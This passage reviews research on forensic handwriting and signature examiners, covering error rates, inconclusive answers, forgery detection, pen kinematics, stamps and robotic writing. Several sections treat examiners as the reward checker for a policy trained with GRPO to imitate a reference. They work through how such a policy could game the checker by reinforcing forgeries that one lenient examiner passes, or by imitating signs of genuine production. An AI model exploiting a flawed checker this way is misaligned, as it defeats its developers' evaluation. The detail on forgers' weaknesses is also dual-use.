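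The error rate also depends on how hard the provider makes the test. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) says that many forensic proficiency tests are too easy. For example, people with no fingerprint experience got many of the answers right on a set of fingerprint tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS). The company's *CTS PTRC Statement* acknowledges that one of its firearms tests was harder than intended. These examples come from other disciplines, but a provider could similarly lower the error rate on a handwriting test by choosing writers with very different handwriting.

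Individual examiners' scores are based on few comparisons. *Curriculum Vitae of James A. Blanco*, filed in a US court, reports a personal error rate of zero on CTS tests taken twice a year. A clean record doesn't establish a rate of zero, because an examiner who errs on 3% of comparisons still has about a 30% chance of getting 40 independent ones right.

Casework cannot establish examiners' error rates, since examiners seldom learn whether they were right. Found describes an older professional culture in which examiners treated court acceptance and case outcomes as validation. But a conviction may result from the examiner's opinion, so it isn't an independent check on that opinion.

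### How to count an inconclusive answer

An error rate depends on how inconclusive answers are counted, since an examiner who always answers "inconclusive" never makes an error. In the FBI and Noblis study, two participants answered "no conclusion" on 55% and 71% of their comparisons. ASFDE distinguishes an overall error rate, which divides wrong answers by all answers, from a called error rate, which leaves out the inconclusive ones. For definite false positives in the FBI and Noblis study, the overall rate is 3.1% and the called rate is 3.6%. If the "probably" answers are also left out, 9.4% of the definite answers on different-writer sets were wrong.

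Whether examiners or laypeople appear better at the task can depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. Bird, Found and Rogers (2010), in *Forensic Document Examiners' Skill in Distinguishing Between Natural and Disguised Handwriting Behaviors*, showed both groups 140 pairs of natural and disguised writings. Participants could answer natural, disguised or inconclusive. Examiners were wrong on 4.3% of trials and laypeople on 12.2%. But laypeople were also right more often, on 80% of trials against 73%, because they gave fewer inconclusive answers (8.4% against 23.1%).

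Three ways of scoring these answers give three different results:

| Score | Examiners | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all answers | 73% | 80% |
| Right, out of answers other than "inconclusive" | 94% | 87% |
| Right, with each "inconclusive" counted as half right | 84% | 84% |

Bird and colleagues concluded that caution characterizes the examiners' expertise. On this view, knowing when the evidence is too weak is part of the skill. Robson and colleagues object that this caution may only be a willingness to say "inconclusive". Laypeople told to commit themselves only when extremely confident would probably also give more inconclusive answers and make fewer errors.

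The numbers partly support this objection. Laypeople would have matched the examiners' results if they had withheld about 15 more answers in every hundred, roughly 8 wrong and 7 right. Because that split is nearly even, they would have needed only to recognize when they were guessing. The study did not ask them to try, so it is unknown whether they could have. The study doesn't show that examiners can see signs of disguise that laypeople miss.

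Caution alone can't explain the wider gap between experts and laypeople, most of which concerns who wrote a sample. Crot and Marquis averaged results from studies of text and signatures, and report that experts were wrong on 2.6% of answers and inconclusive on 22.0%, while laypeople were wrong on 20.2% and inconclusive on 8.1%. If laypeople withheld enough answers to match the experts' inconclusive rate, and all of those answers were wrong ones, they would still be wrong about 6% of the time. The comparison is rough because inconclusive rates vary enormously between studies, but it suggests that examiners have some real ability to tell writers apart.

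Robson and colleagues used fingerprints to demonstrate the underlying problem. They gave 44 examiners difficult pairs of prints and asked them to rate, from 1 to 12, how sure they were that both came from the same finger. When ratings of 7 or more were counted as "same", 86% of "same" answers were correct, and examiners recognized 77% of the pairs that did match. Relabeling the least confident ratings, 6 and 7, as inconclusive raised the first figure to 89% and lowered the second to 70%, although the examiners' ability had not changed.

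Their remedy is to ask examiners separately which source is more likely and whether the evidence is good enough to report a conclusion. The first answer measures how well examiners can tell sources apart, and the second shows how cautious they are. Hicklin and colleagues used a five-level scale that combines the two. In their results, examiners answered "no conclusion" 1.7 times as often when the writers differed as when they were the same, so treating those answers as missing throws away some evidence about the source.

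### Objections to the trials

The legal scholars Michael Risinger, Mark Denbeaux and Michael Saks began to attack handwriting identification in 1989, and their criticism helped bring about the trials. Some practitioners agree with part of it. In *Critical Issues Affecting the Reliability and Admissibility of Handwriting Identification Opinion Evidence* (2018), Sulner, who had been an examiner for more than forty years, calls the work a technical skill and not a science. Examiners have traditionally justified it by asserting that no two people write exactly alike. Sulner replies that this would not make the method a science even if it were true. The assertion also doesn't establish how often an examiner mistakes one writer for another.

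The trials can measure how dependable examiners' results are without settling whether the method is a science. Risinger and Saks themselves accepted in 1996, in a passage that Found quotes, that science can test the results of a process even if the process is not scientific. Found therefore proposed treating examiners as instruments that need calibration before and during use.

A second objection is that the test material or the participants may be unrepresentative. In the FBI and Noblis study, 80% of participants said the comparisons were about as difficult as their casework. This is weak evidence, because participants also found many of the comparisons they got wrong easy. When Hicklin and colleagues excluded the examiners who had been wrong most often on comparisons they had not thought difficult, the figure was 82%. Participation was voluntary, and only 64 of the 86 participants completed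 at least 90 comparisons. Examiners who expect to do badly have a reason not to take part, so error rates across the profession could be higher than the study found.

Courts have raised a more specific problem, that performance on one task may be weak evidence of performance on another. In *United States v. Johnsted*, a federal judge excluded an examiner's testimony because existing tests did not establish that examiners could reliably compare hand printing. Hicklin and colleagues designed their study partly to address this and found no association between error rates and whether the writing was printed or cursive. Further studies can fill such gaps, but only for the conditions they test. In *United States v. Hines* (1999), which Found also quotes, the argument was that no single test could cover the range of an examiner's abilities, given the variety of pens, states of health and kinds of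 forgery.

ASFDE warns against deriving one error rate for all examiners and all types of writing, and against treating a published rate as the probability that a particular report is wrong. Hicklin and colleagues give largely the same warning about their own averages, which include both examiners who made no false positives and one who made them on a quarter of different-writer sets.

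## Error rates of examiners on imitated and disguised writing

Examiners make far more errors when a writer is trying to deceive them. The Australian trials by Found and Rogers showed this for simulation, and the figures that ASFDE gives for disguise follow the same pattern. The error rates come from five trials of handwritten text, with 30,100 opinions in all:

| | Natural writing | Writing meant to deceive |
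|---|---|---|
| By the known writer | 0.12% | 12.07% (disguise) |
| By someone else | 0.96% | 16.7% (simulation) |

Examiners were about 100 times as likely to wrongly reject the known writer when the writing was disguised, and about 17 times as likely to accept the wrong writer when it was imitated. A policy rewarded for resembling a reference is in the forger's position, so the 16.7% error rate on imitated writing is the more relevant figure.

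The 16.7% error rate on simulations is also unstable. In the first three trials, according to ASFDE, examiners erred on only 0.8% of simulations and 1.4% of disguised samples. If all five trials contributed equally, error rates in the last two must have averaged about 41% on simulations and 28% on disguised samples. ASFDE suggests that the examiners may have been tired or that the later samples may have been harder. Fatigue alone seems less likely, because tired examiners should also have made more mistakes on natural writing, and they made few of those across the series. This argument fails if the last two trials contained little natural writing. If harder forgeries explain the rise, then 16.7% is an average over easy and difficult forgeries, and a test with a different mix would give a different error rate.

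Found and Rogers' full program at La Trobe University covered signatures as well as text. NIST reports that 4.1% of the 45,850 opinions on signatures were wrong and 43% were inconclusive. Of the 32,050 opinions on text, 2.6% were wrong and 24.6% were inconclusive. These figures don't establish that signatures are harder to judge, because the mix of genuine, disguised and simulated samples varied between trials.

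Commercial proficiency tests provide little evidence of how well examiners detect forgery. A member of the NIST working group reviewed ten years of summary reports from Collaborative Testing Services, up to 2017, and found no simulated signatures and no simulated or disguised text.

### The 2003 signature trial

The 2003 trial by Found and Rogers shows in more detail how examiners respond to imitations. Its two forgers were university staff who had forged signatures for earlier studies. Each practiced 105 times and copied freehand. The researchers put all 168 of their attempts into the test, including those from the first day. A forger outside the laboratory would probably use only the best attempt.

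The test also contained 50 genuine signatures, 21 disguised ones and 21 auto-simulations, in which the known writer tried to make the signature look like someone else's forgery. Twenty examiners judged all 260 signatures against 21 known ones, and gave an opinion on both the writer and the process:

| Signature type | Known writer wrote it | Inconclusive on writer | Simulated or disguised | Natural | Inconclusive on process |
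|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Disguised | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 75.7% | 23.8% |
| Auto-simulated | 0.5% | 99.5% | 92.9% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Simulated | 0.1% | 99.9% | 95.6% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

Two of the 5,200 authorship opinions were wrong, an error rate of 0.04%. No examiner said that someone else had written any of the signatures, although someone else had written 168 of them. Examiners almost always gave inconclusive opinions about who wrote the simulations.

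Eighteen of the 20 examiners reported signs of simulation or disguise in all 168 simulations. But an auto-simulation can show the same signs, and the examiners gave nearly identical answers for the two types. Found and Rogers conclude that the examiners could detect simulation or disguise but could not use that finding to form an opinion on who the writer was.

Both errors came from one pair of examiners, who checked each other's work but still accepted one simulation as the known writer's natural signature. Most examiners worked in pairs or groups of three and submitted a single booklet of agreed answers, which the researchers counted once for each person, so this mistake was recorded as two errors. The pair was also less sure than the others about the rest of the simulations, reporting signs of simulation or disguise in 94 and reaching no opinion on the process in 73.

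The known writer's disguises were mostly weak, so examiners usually took them for natural signatures and named the right writer. They were wrong about how the signatures were produced but right about who wrote them, the reverse of what happened with a good auto-simulation.

Although the trial is strong evidence about these signatures, it is weak evidence about forgery in general, because all 168 simulations came from two people copying one signature. Even thousands of opinions on them cannot show how a more skilled forger would have done. Examiners also saw every attempt, and after seeing dozens by the same forger, an examiner may start to recognize that forger's habits, even though Found and Rogers told examiners to compare each questioned signature separately with the known ones.

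### Inconclusive answers and rewards

A reward normally has to give every output a number, so a developer who used these examiners as a checker would have to decide what "inconclusive" was worth. Suppose that "the known writer wrote it" earns 1 and "someone else wrote it" earns 0. The authorship opinions from the 2003 trial would then produce these average rewards:

| Reward for "inconclusive" | Genuine signatures | Simulations |
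|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None, with the answer left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If inconclusive answers score 0, the examiners make an excellent checker, accepting nearly all the genuine signatures and almost none of the simulations. Leaving those answers out works much worse, though it seems more neutral. The only simulation with a definite answer is the one that fooled a pair of examiners, so simulations get the same average score as genuine signatures.

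A reward of 0 for doubt works well here because the examiners were seldom unsure about genuine signatures. But in another La Trobe trial, one of the seven examiners whose results NIST gives was inconclusive on 85% of the genuine signatures. With that examiner as the checker, the same reward would penalize most of the writing the policy was supposed to match.

Giving half credit for an inconclusive verdict can have the same effect as giving full credit, because GRPO, the optimizer described earlier, compares each output only with the others in its group and divides by the spread of their rewards. Suppose an examiner rejects 12 of 16 attempts and is inconclusive on the other four. With half credit, those four get an advantage of about 1.7, the same as if the examiner had accepted them. The optimizer therefore makes doubtful outputs more common, even though the examiner accepted none of them.

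If the examiner is inconclusive on all 16 attempts, every reward is the same and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the examiner mistakenly passes one attempt, its advantage is about 3.9 whether the other 15 received 0 or 0.5. Training against the examiners of the 2003 trial would mostly have produced long stretches of identical scores, and would have very strongly reinforced any simulation they passed.

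Process opinions would be a better basis for a reward. In the 2003 trial, they would have allowed a developer to give 95.6% of the simulations a reward of 0 because examiners had found signs of imitation, not merely because they had declined to answer. The question that stopped the examiners, who did the writing, doesn't arise in training because the developer already knows that the policy produced every output being scored. The developer may not know how the policy produced it, which is closer to the question a process opinion answers.

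### How reliable process opinions are

In *Forensic handwriting examiners' opinions on the process of production*, Bird, Found and colleagues (2010) studied inconclusive opinions on authorship from a larger set of blind trials. Examiners gave 4,368 such opinions on simulated signatures. In 87.9% of these, the examiner still correctly judged that the signature was not natural, and in only 0.85% the examiner wrongly judged that it was. In the rest, the examiner was undecided about the process too. These percentages are not detection rates for all simulations, because they leave out every case in which the examiner named or excluded a writer.

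This was less often true of disguised signatures. Of 1,241 inconclusive opinions on them, 57.0% came with a correct process opinion and 7.3% with a wrong one. Bird and colleagues recommend that examiners be willing to report a process opinion by itself, since evidence that a signature is not genuine may be valuable even if nobody can say who wrote it.

A correct process opinion can also lead to a wrong conclusion about the writer. Examiners wrongly excluded the known writer in 241 opinions on disguised signatures. In 69.3% of these, they correctly noticed that the signature was unnatural but mistook the known writer's disguise for another person's work.

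One of the seven examiners in the NIST results correctly excluded the known writer on 87.9% of simulations and made no errors on them, but wrongly excluded the known writer on 86.4% of disguised signatures. NIST explains that the examiner treated differences from the known signatures as evidence of a different writer. This examiner would have looked highly skilled on a test containing only genuine and simulated signatures.

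Examiners are also less good at telling whether unnatural writing is disguised or simulated. Bird, Found and Rogers (2013) report in *Predictors of Disguised and Simulated Handwritten Text* that examiners tend to call simulated text disguised, which suggests that they are wrong about what distinguishes the two. The researchers compared examiners' verdicts with the features they had described. A changed slope seemed to indicate disguise, while tremor and letter construction seemed to indicate simulation. But people disguise their writing in many ways and the examiners often disagreed, so these features need further testing before examiners can rely on them.

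For a similarity reward, confusing simulation with disguise would matter little, because either finding means that the output was not natural. Mistaking either one for natural writing would be more serious. An experiment on practice suggests that this mistake may be more likely with text than it was with the signatures in the 2003 trial.

### Practice, forgers and examiners

Bird, Stoel and colleagues (2011), in *Skill Characteristics of Forensic Handwriting Examiners Associated with Simulated Handwritten Text*, gave examiners 100 pairs of samples. One sample in each pair was the known writer's natural handwriting, and the other was either that writer's disguised handwriting or another person's simulation. Only some forgers had practiced, and only some had the target text in the known writer's hand to copy from. Those without it had to work out how the known writer would have written the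 text.

Neither advantage made a statistically significant difference to how often examiners were right or wrong. Examiners gave many wrong and inconclusive answers on simulations under all the conditions, so a forger may not need much preparation to mislead them or leave them unsure, at least with text. Practice may still help, since the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and these forgers practiced without learning which attempts an examiner would accept.

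Differences between individual forgers can be large. Hammond (2009), in *Forensic Document Examiners' Expertise in the Examination of Text-Based Signatures*, had eight people with no special training produce 45 simulations of one person's signature. Eleven examiners compared 60 signatures (the 45 simulations, nine genuine signatures and six disguised ones) with 18 known signatures. Five examiners worked alone and six worked in pairs, giving eight sets of answers and 480 opinions.

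Of those opinions, 50.4% were correct, 47.9% were inconclusive and 1.7% were wrong. Seven of the eight errors were on simulations, all by the same forger. All eight errors came from one examiner, in one of the eight sets of answers.

The average error rate on simulations was 7 in 360, or 1.9%, but one examiner made all seven errors, for an individual rate of 7 in 45, or 16%. The other examiners made no errors on simulations, and seven of the eight forgers never fooled anyone. All the errors were qualified opinions, so a checker that accepted only definite opinions would have accepted none of the simulations.

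The examiners in the NIST results varied even more. One wrongly attributed 53.4% of simulations to the known writer, but was right about the rest and recognized every genuine and disguised signature. These results are what one would expect from someone who accepts any sample that looks similar enough, which is also how a fixed similarity score works. Another examiner in the same trial recognized every genuine signature and correctly excluded the known writer on every simulation, so the simulations contained enough information to be detected. A third wrongly excluded the known writer on 66.7% of the genuine signatures, which NIST attributes to underestimating how much a person's signature naturally varies.

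### Examiners compared with laypeople

Two experiments by the engineer Moshe Kam and his coworkers compared examiners with laypeople on the same forgeries. In the first, *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues, 2001), both groups compared six questioned signatures with six known ones, without knowing how many of the questioned signatures were genuine. Examiners accepted a signature that was not genuine in 0.49% of cases, and laypeople did so in 6.47%. Examiners rejected a genuine signature in 7.05% of cases, and laypeople in 26.1%.

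The examiners made fewer errors of both kinds than the laypeople. A stricter threshold would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other, so greater strictness cannot explain the examiners' advantage, although a greater readiness to withhold an opinion could explain some of it. The researchers also paid the laypeople under three schemes, in case the laypeople were not trying hard enough, and found no significant difference between the schemes.

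In the second experiment, reported in *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners*, Kam, Abichandani and Hewett (2015) gave 19 examiners and 26 laypeople packages of six known and two questioned handwritten documents. Examiners again detected simulations better than laypeople, and they never called a genuine document a simulation. But according to ASFDE, their false positive rate (accepting a simulation as genuine) was 9.97%, about 20 times the rate in the signature experiment. In that earlier experiment, examiners were more likely to reject a genuine signature than to accept an imitation.

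Holmes, Ostrum and Barton (2011), in *Online Proficiency Testing for Signature Comparison by Forensic Document Examiners and Non-Examiners*, found a similar advantage for examiners in an online test. Thirty-two examiners and 32 non-examiners judged 42 simulations and eight genuine signatures. The examiners gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Their results did not differ significantly from those of examiners who had worked on paper in a La Trobe trial with the same known writer and forgers. This offers some reassurance about trials that rely on images, such as Hammond's, where participants worked from printed scans.

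### Signature complexity

Examiners' advantage over novices depends on how complex the signature is. Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024), in *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, gave 45 examiners and 101 novices nine signature comparisons at three levels of complexity. Examiners did better than novices on signatures of medium and high complexity, but not on simple ones. NIST cites earlier work in which examiners' ratings of complexity depended mainly on how often the line turned and how often it crossed or retraced itself. When a signature has few of these features, there are fewer places where a forger could make a mistake and an examiner could find it.

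Scurich and colleagues report sensitivity, the share of positive cases that examiners classified correctly, and specificity, the same share for negative cases. The risk of accepting a forgery follows from one or the other, depending on whether "positive" means a simulated signature or a genuine one:

| Complexity | Sensitivity | Specificity | Simulations missed if "positive" means simulated | Simulations missed if "positive" means genuine |
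|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65% | 73% | 35% | 27% |
| Medium | 79% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| High | 79% | 83% | 21% | 17% |

Examiners did worst on simple signatures on either reading. The difference between medium and high complexity is harder to interpret, because the nine comparisons include only a few signatures at each level, so one unusually good or bad forgery could change the result. Sensitivity for disguise was only 11% and did not vary with complexity. Scurich and colleagues did not design the study to estimate error rates in casework, and they warn that its materials and conditions may differ from those of real examinations.

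### Forgers who never learn the verdict

The studies differ widely in how often examiners accepted a simulation as the known writer's work:

| Study | Design | Forgers | Simulations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text trials, ASFDE | Five trials, 30,100 opinions on all kinds of writing | People other than the known writer | 16.7% overall, 0.8% in the first three trials |
| Found and Rogers | 20 examiners, 260 signatures | Two, with experience from earlier studies and 105 practices each | 0.06% |
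| Kam and colleagues (2001) | Six known and six questioned signatures | People other than the known writer | 0.49% |
| Hammond | 11 examiners, 60 signatures | Eight without special training | 1.9% |
| Kam and colleagues (2015) | 19 examiners, handwritten documents | People trying to imitate the known writer | 9.97% |
| Scurich and colleagues | 45 examiners, nine signature comparisons | Simulators of signatures at three levels of complexity | 5–27% or 21–35%, depending on the meaning of "positive" |

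The 2003 trial has the best-documented preparation by forgers and the lowest acceptance rate. But the studies used different handwriting, answer scales and examiners, and any of these could outweigh the effect of the forgers' skill, so the comparison is no evidence that practice makes forgeries less convincing. In the 2003 trial, for instance, examiners could say that a signature was simulated without deciding who wrote it.

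None of these forgers learned from the examiners' verdicts. The La Trobe program instead gave feedback to the examiners, who received images of the questioned signatures after each trial with their own answers, the correct answers and the other participants' answers, so that they could study their mistakes. According to NIST, it is unknown whether this feedback reduced errors in their casework.

The acceptance rates above are only a starting point for a policy that is scored on every attempt, and Hammond's results suggest that its later progress could depend heavily on the examiner. Suppose a policy initially produced the same mixture of forgeries as the eight forgers, and earned a reward whenever an examiner gave at least a qualified opinion that the known writer had signed. With the examiner who made the errors, 16% of its first attempts would pass, all in the style of one forger. Training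 would make that style more common and eliminate the other seven, so the acceptance rate would rise even if no forgery got any better. With any of the other examiners, training would have nothing to reinforce until the policy happened to produce a better forgery than any of the 45.

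## What imitation changes in the movement of the pen

Examiners can often recognize a simulation even when its shape closely matches the original, because a forger moves the pen differently from the signature's owner. People sign their own names quickly and without planning each stroke. *Classification and Verification of Online Handwritten Signatures* (2016) describes genuine signing as ballistic movement, in which the muscles reach top speed very quickly. A forger instead tries to produce a visual pattern and keeps checking where the pen is. Checking takes time, and each correction interrupts the stroke.

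The owner of a signature has a learned plan for the movement, which researchers call a motor program. *Motor Equivalence and Handwriting* (Caligiuri, 2013) describes this plan as a general spatial code, not a set of commands to particular muscles, so it still works when the hand or the writing surface changes. Caligiuri had three people sign their names under nine conditions, such as wearing a wrist brace, writing on an upright surface or fitting the signature into a narrow space. Size, speed and pressure changed with the conditions, but the duration of the strokes stayed fairly constant. The experiment was very small and included no formal statistical tests. If the pattern holds more widely, unusual speed or pressure may only mean that the owner was short of space, and unusual stroke durations are better evidence of forgery.

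### Reading movement from ink

Researchers describe pen movement mainly by four quantities. Duration is the time a stroke takes, and pen pressure is the force of the tip on the surface. Velocity and jerk both come from the pen's position $s(t)$ at time $t$:

$$\text{velocity} = \frac{ds}{dt}, \qquad \text{acceleration} = \frac{d^2s}{dt^2}, \qquad \text{jerk} = \frac{d^3s}{dt^3}.$$

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it measures how uneven a movement is. A smooth stroke speeds up and slows down once, while a stroke with corrections does so several times, which raises the jerk.

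A digitizing tablet records the position and pressure of the pen hundreds of times a second. An examiner with only a sheet of paper has to infer the movement from the ink:

| Quantity | Ink on paper | Digitizing tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Only indirectly, through signs of speed | Measured |
| Velocity | Roughly, from changes along the line and the way strokes begin and end | Calculated from position and time |
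| Jerk | Not measurable, though a shaky line may suggest it | Calculated from position and time |
| Pen pressure | Roughly, from indentation and the look of the line | Measured, if the sensor is reliable |

There is some evidence that examiners can judge from the ink how fast someone wrote. *An Analysis of Forensic Document Examiner (FDE) Aptitude* (Caligiuri, Mohammed and McClary, 2018) reports that examiners have done this reliably even from photocopies, provided the copies were early-generation.

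Caligiuri, Mohammed and colleagues (2018), in *Kinematic Validation of FDE Determinations about Writership in Handwriting Examination*, tested the connection indirectly, without using forgeries. They had 37 people write the word "Alabama" on paper laid over a tablet and gave four examiners scans of the ink. The more two cursive samples differed in the pressure and peak velocity of their downstrokes, the less the examiners believed that one person had written both. The correlation was −0.65 for each quantity. The examiners may have seen traces of movement in the ink, or responded to differences in shape that tend to accompany differences in movement.

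### Genuine and imitated signatures on a tablet

*Dynamic Characteristics of Signatures* (Mohammed, Found and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest set of measurements. Sixty people each wrote their own signature 10 times and imitated three model signatures 15 times each, producing 600 genuine signatures and 2,700 simulations. Stroke duration, velocity and pressure differed between genuine signatures and simulations, regardless of the style of the forger's own signature or the model. Differences in size and jerk depended on style. Jerk is therefore a less dependable sign of forgery than we would expect from the idea that forgers hesitate and correct their strokes.

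A forger's own style also affects how upstrokes differ from downstrokes. Mohammed, Found and colleagues (2012) found in *Dynamics of Stroke Direction in Genuine and Simulated Signatures* that upstrokes in genuine signatures were 19% longer and 15% faster than downstrokes, with 14% less pressure. When imitating, forgers whose own signatures were mostly illegible exaggerated the difference in length, while those with more legible signatures reduced it. A checker that looked for only one of these changes would therefore miss some forgers.

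A clearer difference appears in how long strokes relate to short ones. In practiced movement, people make long strokes faster, so that a long stroke takes little more time than a short one. This is the isochrony principle. *Nonadherence to the isochrony principle in forged signatures* (2012) tested it on 60 writers by fitting a straight line to the strokes of each signature,

$$T = \alpha + \beta A,$$

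where $T$ is the duration of a stroke and $A$ its height. The slope $\beta$ shows how much extra time a taller stroke takes. It was low in genuine signatures of every style and significantly higher in forged ones. In a pair of examples that Caligiuri gives, the slope is 0.019 for the genuine signature and 0.417 for the forged one, about 22 times as steep. A forger tracing a curve by eye needs more time for a longer curve.

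The forgers in this line of research had little preparation. In an earlier study, *Can Dynamic Features be Used to Discriminate Between Forged and Disguised Signatures?* (Mohammed, Found and colleagues, 2009), each of the 30 forgers practiced only three times before the recording began. The measurements show how copying affects a beginner's movement, before practice could make the copy a learned movement.

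Signature owners also move the pen differently when they are not signing naturally. For *The dynamic character of disguise behavior for text-based, mixed, and stylized signatures* (2011), 90 writers each produced 10 genuine signatures, five disguised ones and five auto-simulations, 1,800 in all. Duration, size, velocity, jerk and pressure each differed between the genuine signatures and at least one of the other two types. Abnormal movement on a tablet therefore does not establish who held the pen, and neither did signs of unnatural writing for examiners in the blind trials.

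### What forgers match and what they miss

Linden, Marquis and Mazzella (2017), in *Forensic analysis of digital dynamic signatures*, measured which features forgers get right. They chose three simple signatures made of initials and collected 30 genuine examples of each over three days. Twenty students and staff received five scanned examples of each signature, practiced, and wrote three imitations on a tablet. Each then picked the best of the three by looking at the ink trace. A feature counted as matched if it fell within the range of the 30 genuine examples:

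| Feature | Signature A | Signature B | Signature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 70% | 55% | 80% |
| Smooth line | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Height and width | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Length of the pen's path | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Total time | 35% | 45% | 15% |
| Pattern of velocity | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Number of stops | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Duration of pen lifts | no lifts | no lifts | 35% |

For all three signatures, the forgers matched the shape more often than the total time. One would expect this, since they had seen only scans and selected their attempts by appearance. A similarity reward that compares only finished outputs selects the same way.

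But the table shows errors in form as well as in movement. The forgers failed to match height, width and path length, which are all visible on paper, about as often as they failed to match the writing time. An examiner with a ruler would have detected many of these imitations without a tablet. Stops during the writing, a feature of movement that one might expect from a hesitant forger, were nearly useless as a sign of imitation.

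When Linden and colleagues considered all the features together, they judged that none of the imitations could pass as genuine. But they knew which signatures were imitations, so the judgment was not blind. They also had to discard the pressure readings. A signing machine set to the same pressure produced different readings on different parts of the tablet, and its lighter settings often registered as high as its heavier ones.

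Genuine movement varies too. One of the three owners had changed her signature only three months earlier, and she wrote it more slowly on each day of the study. A checker given examples from a single day could have mistaken her later signatures for forgeries.

Forgers were more consistent with themselves than with one another. Linden and colleagues took one forger's three imitations as the reference and could distinguish the work of 16 of the other 19 forgers by pen velocity and acceleration. They suggest that each forger settles on a personal way of producing the copy, which might help investigators link several forgeries to one person.

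Forgers often reproduce the pen lifts in a signature, although examiners have traditionally treated unexpected lifts as a sign of simulation. *Exploring the significance of pen lifts as predictors of signature simulation behaviour* (Dewhurst, Ballantyne and Found, 2015) compared 2,280 simulations with 285 genuine signatures by 19 people. In 67% of the simulations, the forger had reproduced both the number and the placement of the lifts. Another 22% had too many lifts and 12% too few, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Complexity in genuine signatures versus forged signatures* (Venkatesh, Sharma and Jasuja, 2025) likewise found that pen lifts did not separate genuine from simulated signatures when the signature was legible or had a simple stylized form.

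In Linden and colleagues' study, by contrast, forgers paused with the pen in the air to look at the model, so their lifts lasted significantly longer. Only one of the three signatures contained a lift, so this result comes from that signature alone. Ink shows where a lift occurred but not how long it lasted.

### Why simple signatures leave less to detect

A complex signature, with many turns and crossings, gives a forger more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a forger reproduces each feature acceptably 90% of the time and the features are independent. The chance of getting all of them right is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ for a signature with five features and $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$ for one with thirty. Real features are not independent, because the same hand movement produces several of them at once, so the true difference is probably smaller. That difference still explains why examiners did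 no better than novices on simple signatures in the experiment by Scurich and colleagues.

Measurements partly support the theory. Venkatesh and colleagues found that simulations usually had fewer turning points and intersections than genuine signatures, so forgers seem to simplify what they copy. But Boshir and Platt (2012), in *The Use of Simple Dimensional Measurements in the Analysis of Simulated Signatures*, found the opposite of what was expected for size. Twenty people imitated one simple and one complex signature 12 times each, and they reproduced the width, height and proportions of the complex one more consistently. The study used only one signature of each kind, so something other than complexity could explain the difference. A complex signature might also give the forger more landmarks for judging size, so complexity could make some features easier to copy and others harder.

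Complexity is also hard to assess consistently. In *Assessing the complexity of handwritten signatures* (Stern, Angel and colleagues, 2018), five examiners rated the complexity of signatures from 123 people on a five-point scale. A pair of examiners gave the same rating about 45% of the time and differed by more than one point about 9% of the time. The estimated correlation was 0.65 between two examiners' ratings and only 0.67 between the same examiner's repeated ratings. Examiners who are more cautious with simple signatures may therefore disagree about which signatures are simple, and an examiner may rate the same signature differently on another day.

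Even simple signatures can be difficult to copy perfectly. Cadola, Margot and Marquis (2013) had forgers from three occupational groups imitate simple signatures by six people, then gave the most successful copies to examiners in proficiency tests. The results suggested that none of the copies was perfect. Forgers had particular trouble with proportions, slant and the shape of capitals and initials.

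### Whether skill removes the traces

If slow, visually guided movement gives a forger away, a forger with better control of the pen should be harder to catch. A blind trial with 42 examiners and 100 questioned signatures tested this by including forgeries by both calligraphers and laypeople. The examiners' rate of wrong opinions was about four times as high for the calligraphers' forgeries as for the laypeople's. Over all the signatures, including genuine and disguised ones, 40% of the 3,100 opinions were correct, 7% were wrong and 52% were inconclusive.

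Skill clearly helped the calligraphers, but the trial measured examiners' verdicts, not pen movements. The calligraphers may have moved the pen more like the owners did, or they may have moved it slowly with enough control to leave a smooth line. A tablet could still expose a forger who moved slowly.

A forger's general experience may matter less than how well their own handwriting fits the handwriting they are imitating. Cadola and colleagues found no trend with age, education, years of practice or time spent on the task, but imitation was easier when the two styles were compatible. A forger with compatible handwriting can use movements that are already automatic. An optimizer would have a similar advantage if its starting policy already produced outputs close to the reference.

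### Stamps, robots and generated handwriting

A machine can copy a signature's shape more accurately than a person can. In China, businesses sell stamps made from a scan of a handwritten signature, and a checker that compared only shapes would have no reason to reject a stamped signature. Li and Liu (2021), in *An examination of handwritten signatures forged using photosensitive signature stamp*, gave five examiners 30 signatures each, half stamped and half handwritten. The examiners had training in the differences, such as the lack of indentation in stamped signatures and the specks of ink that a stamp can leave in blank areas.

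Of the 150 answers the examiners gave using only a microscope, 142 were definite and correct, three were qualified, and five were inconclusive. Adding ink analysis raised the number of definite correct answers to 145. No examiner gave a definite wrong answer. Ink analysis could not have replaced the microscope, because by itself it left 88 of the 150 answers inconclusive. Nearly all the evidence came from physical traces of how the mark reached the paper, which a photograph of the document might not preserve.

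Li and Liu also recount a case in which a suspect confessed to altering a stamped signature so that it showed signs of handwriting, the same signs examiners use to tell stamped signatures from handwritten ones. Checking for evidence of how something was made can catch imitations that checking its form would miss, but only until someone imitates that evidence too.

A writing robot holds a real pen, so it can leave indentations that a stamp does not. In *Distinguishing Characteristics of Robotic Writing* (Dumitra, Guzowski and colleagues, 2019), four examiners distinguished a commercial robot's writing from human samples by its even pressure and by letters that matched exactly when overlaid. In *Research on Recognition of High-level Cartesian Robotic Writing Based on Stroke Angle*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2023) studied robots that other people had modified to write more naturally. They found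 that the position of the deepest part of the groove, measured across the width of each stroke, varied less in the robots' writing than in human writing.

*Research on Stroke Mark Features of Machine Imitative Signature and Handwritten Signature* (Li and Lian, 2025) found the same excessive regularity in ink dots, indentations and stroke width, although the overall form of the machine's signatures was almost identical to the model. Examiners are using the absence of natural variation as evidence, as they do with cut-and-pasted entries. The robots' makers could add variation to these features too. None of the three studies establishes an error rate for examiners who don't expect a robot. *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2026), a statement from OSAC, the US body that coordinates forensic standards, says that research on whether examiners can tell machine writing from human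 writing is limited.

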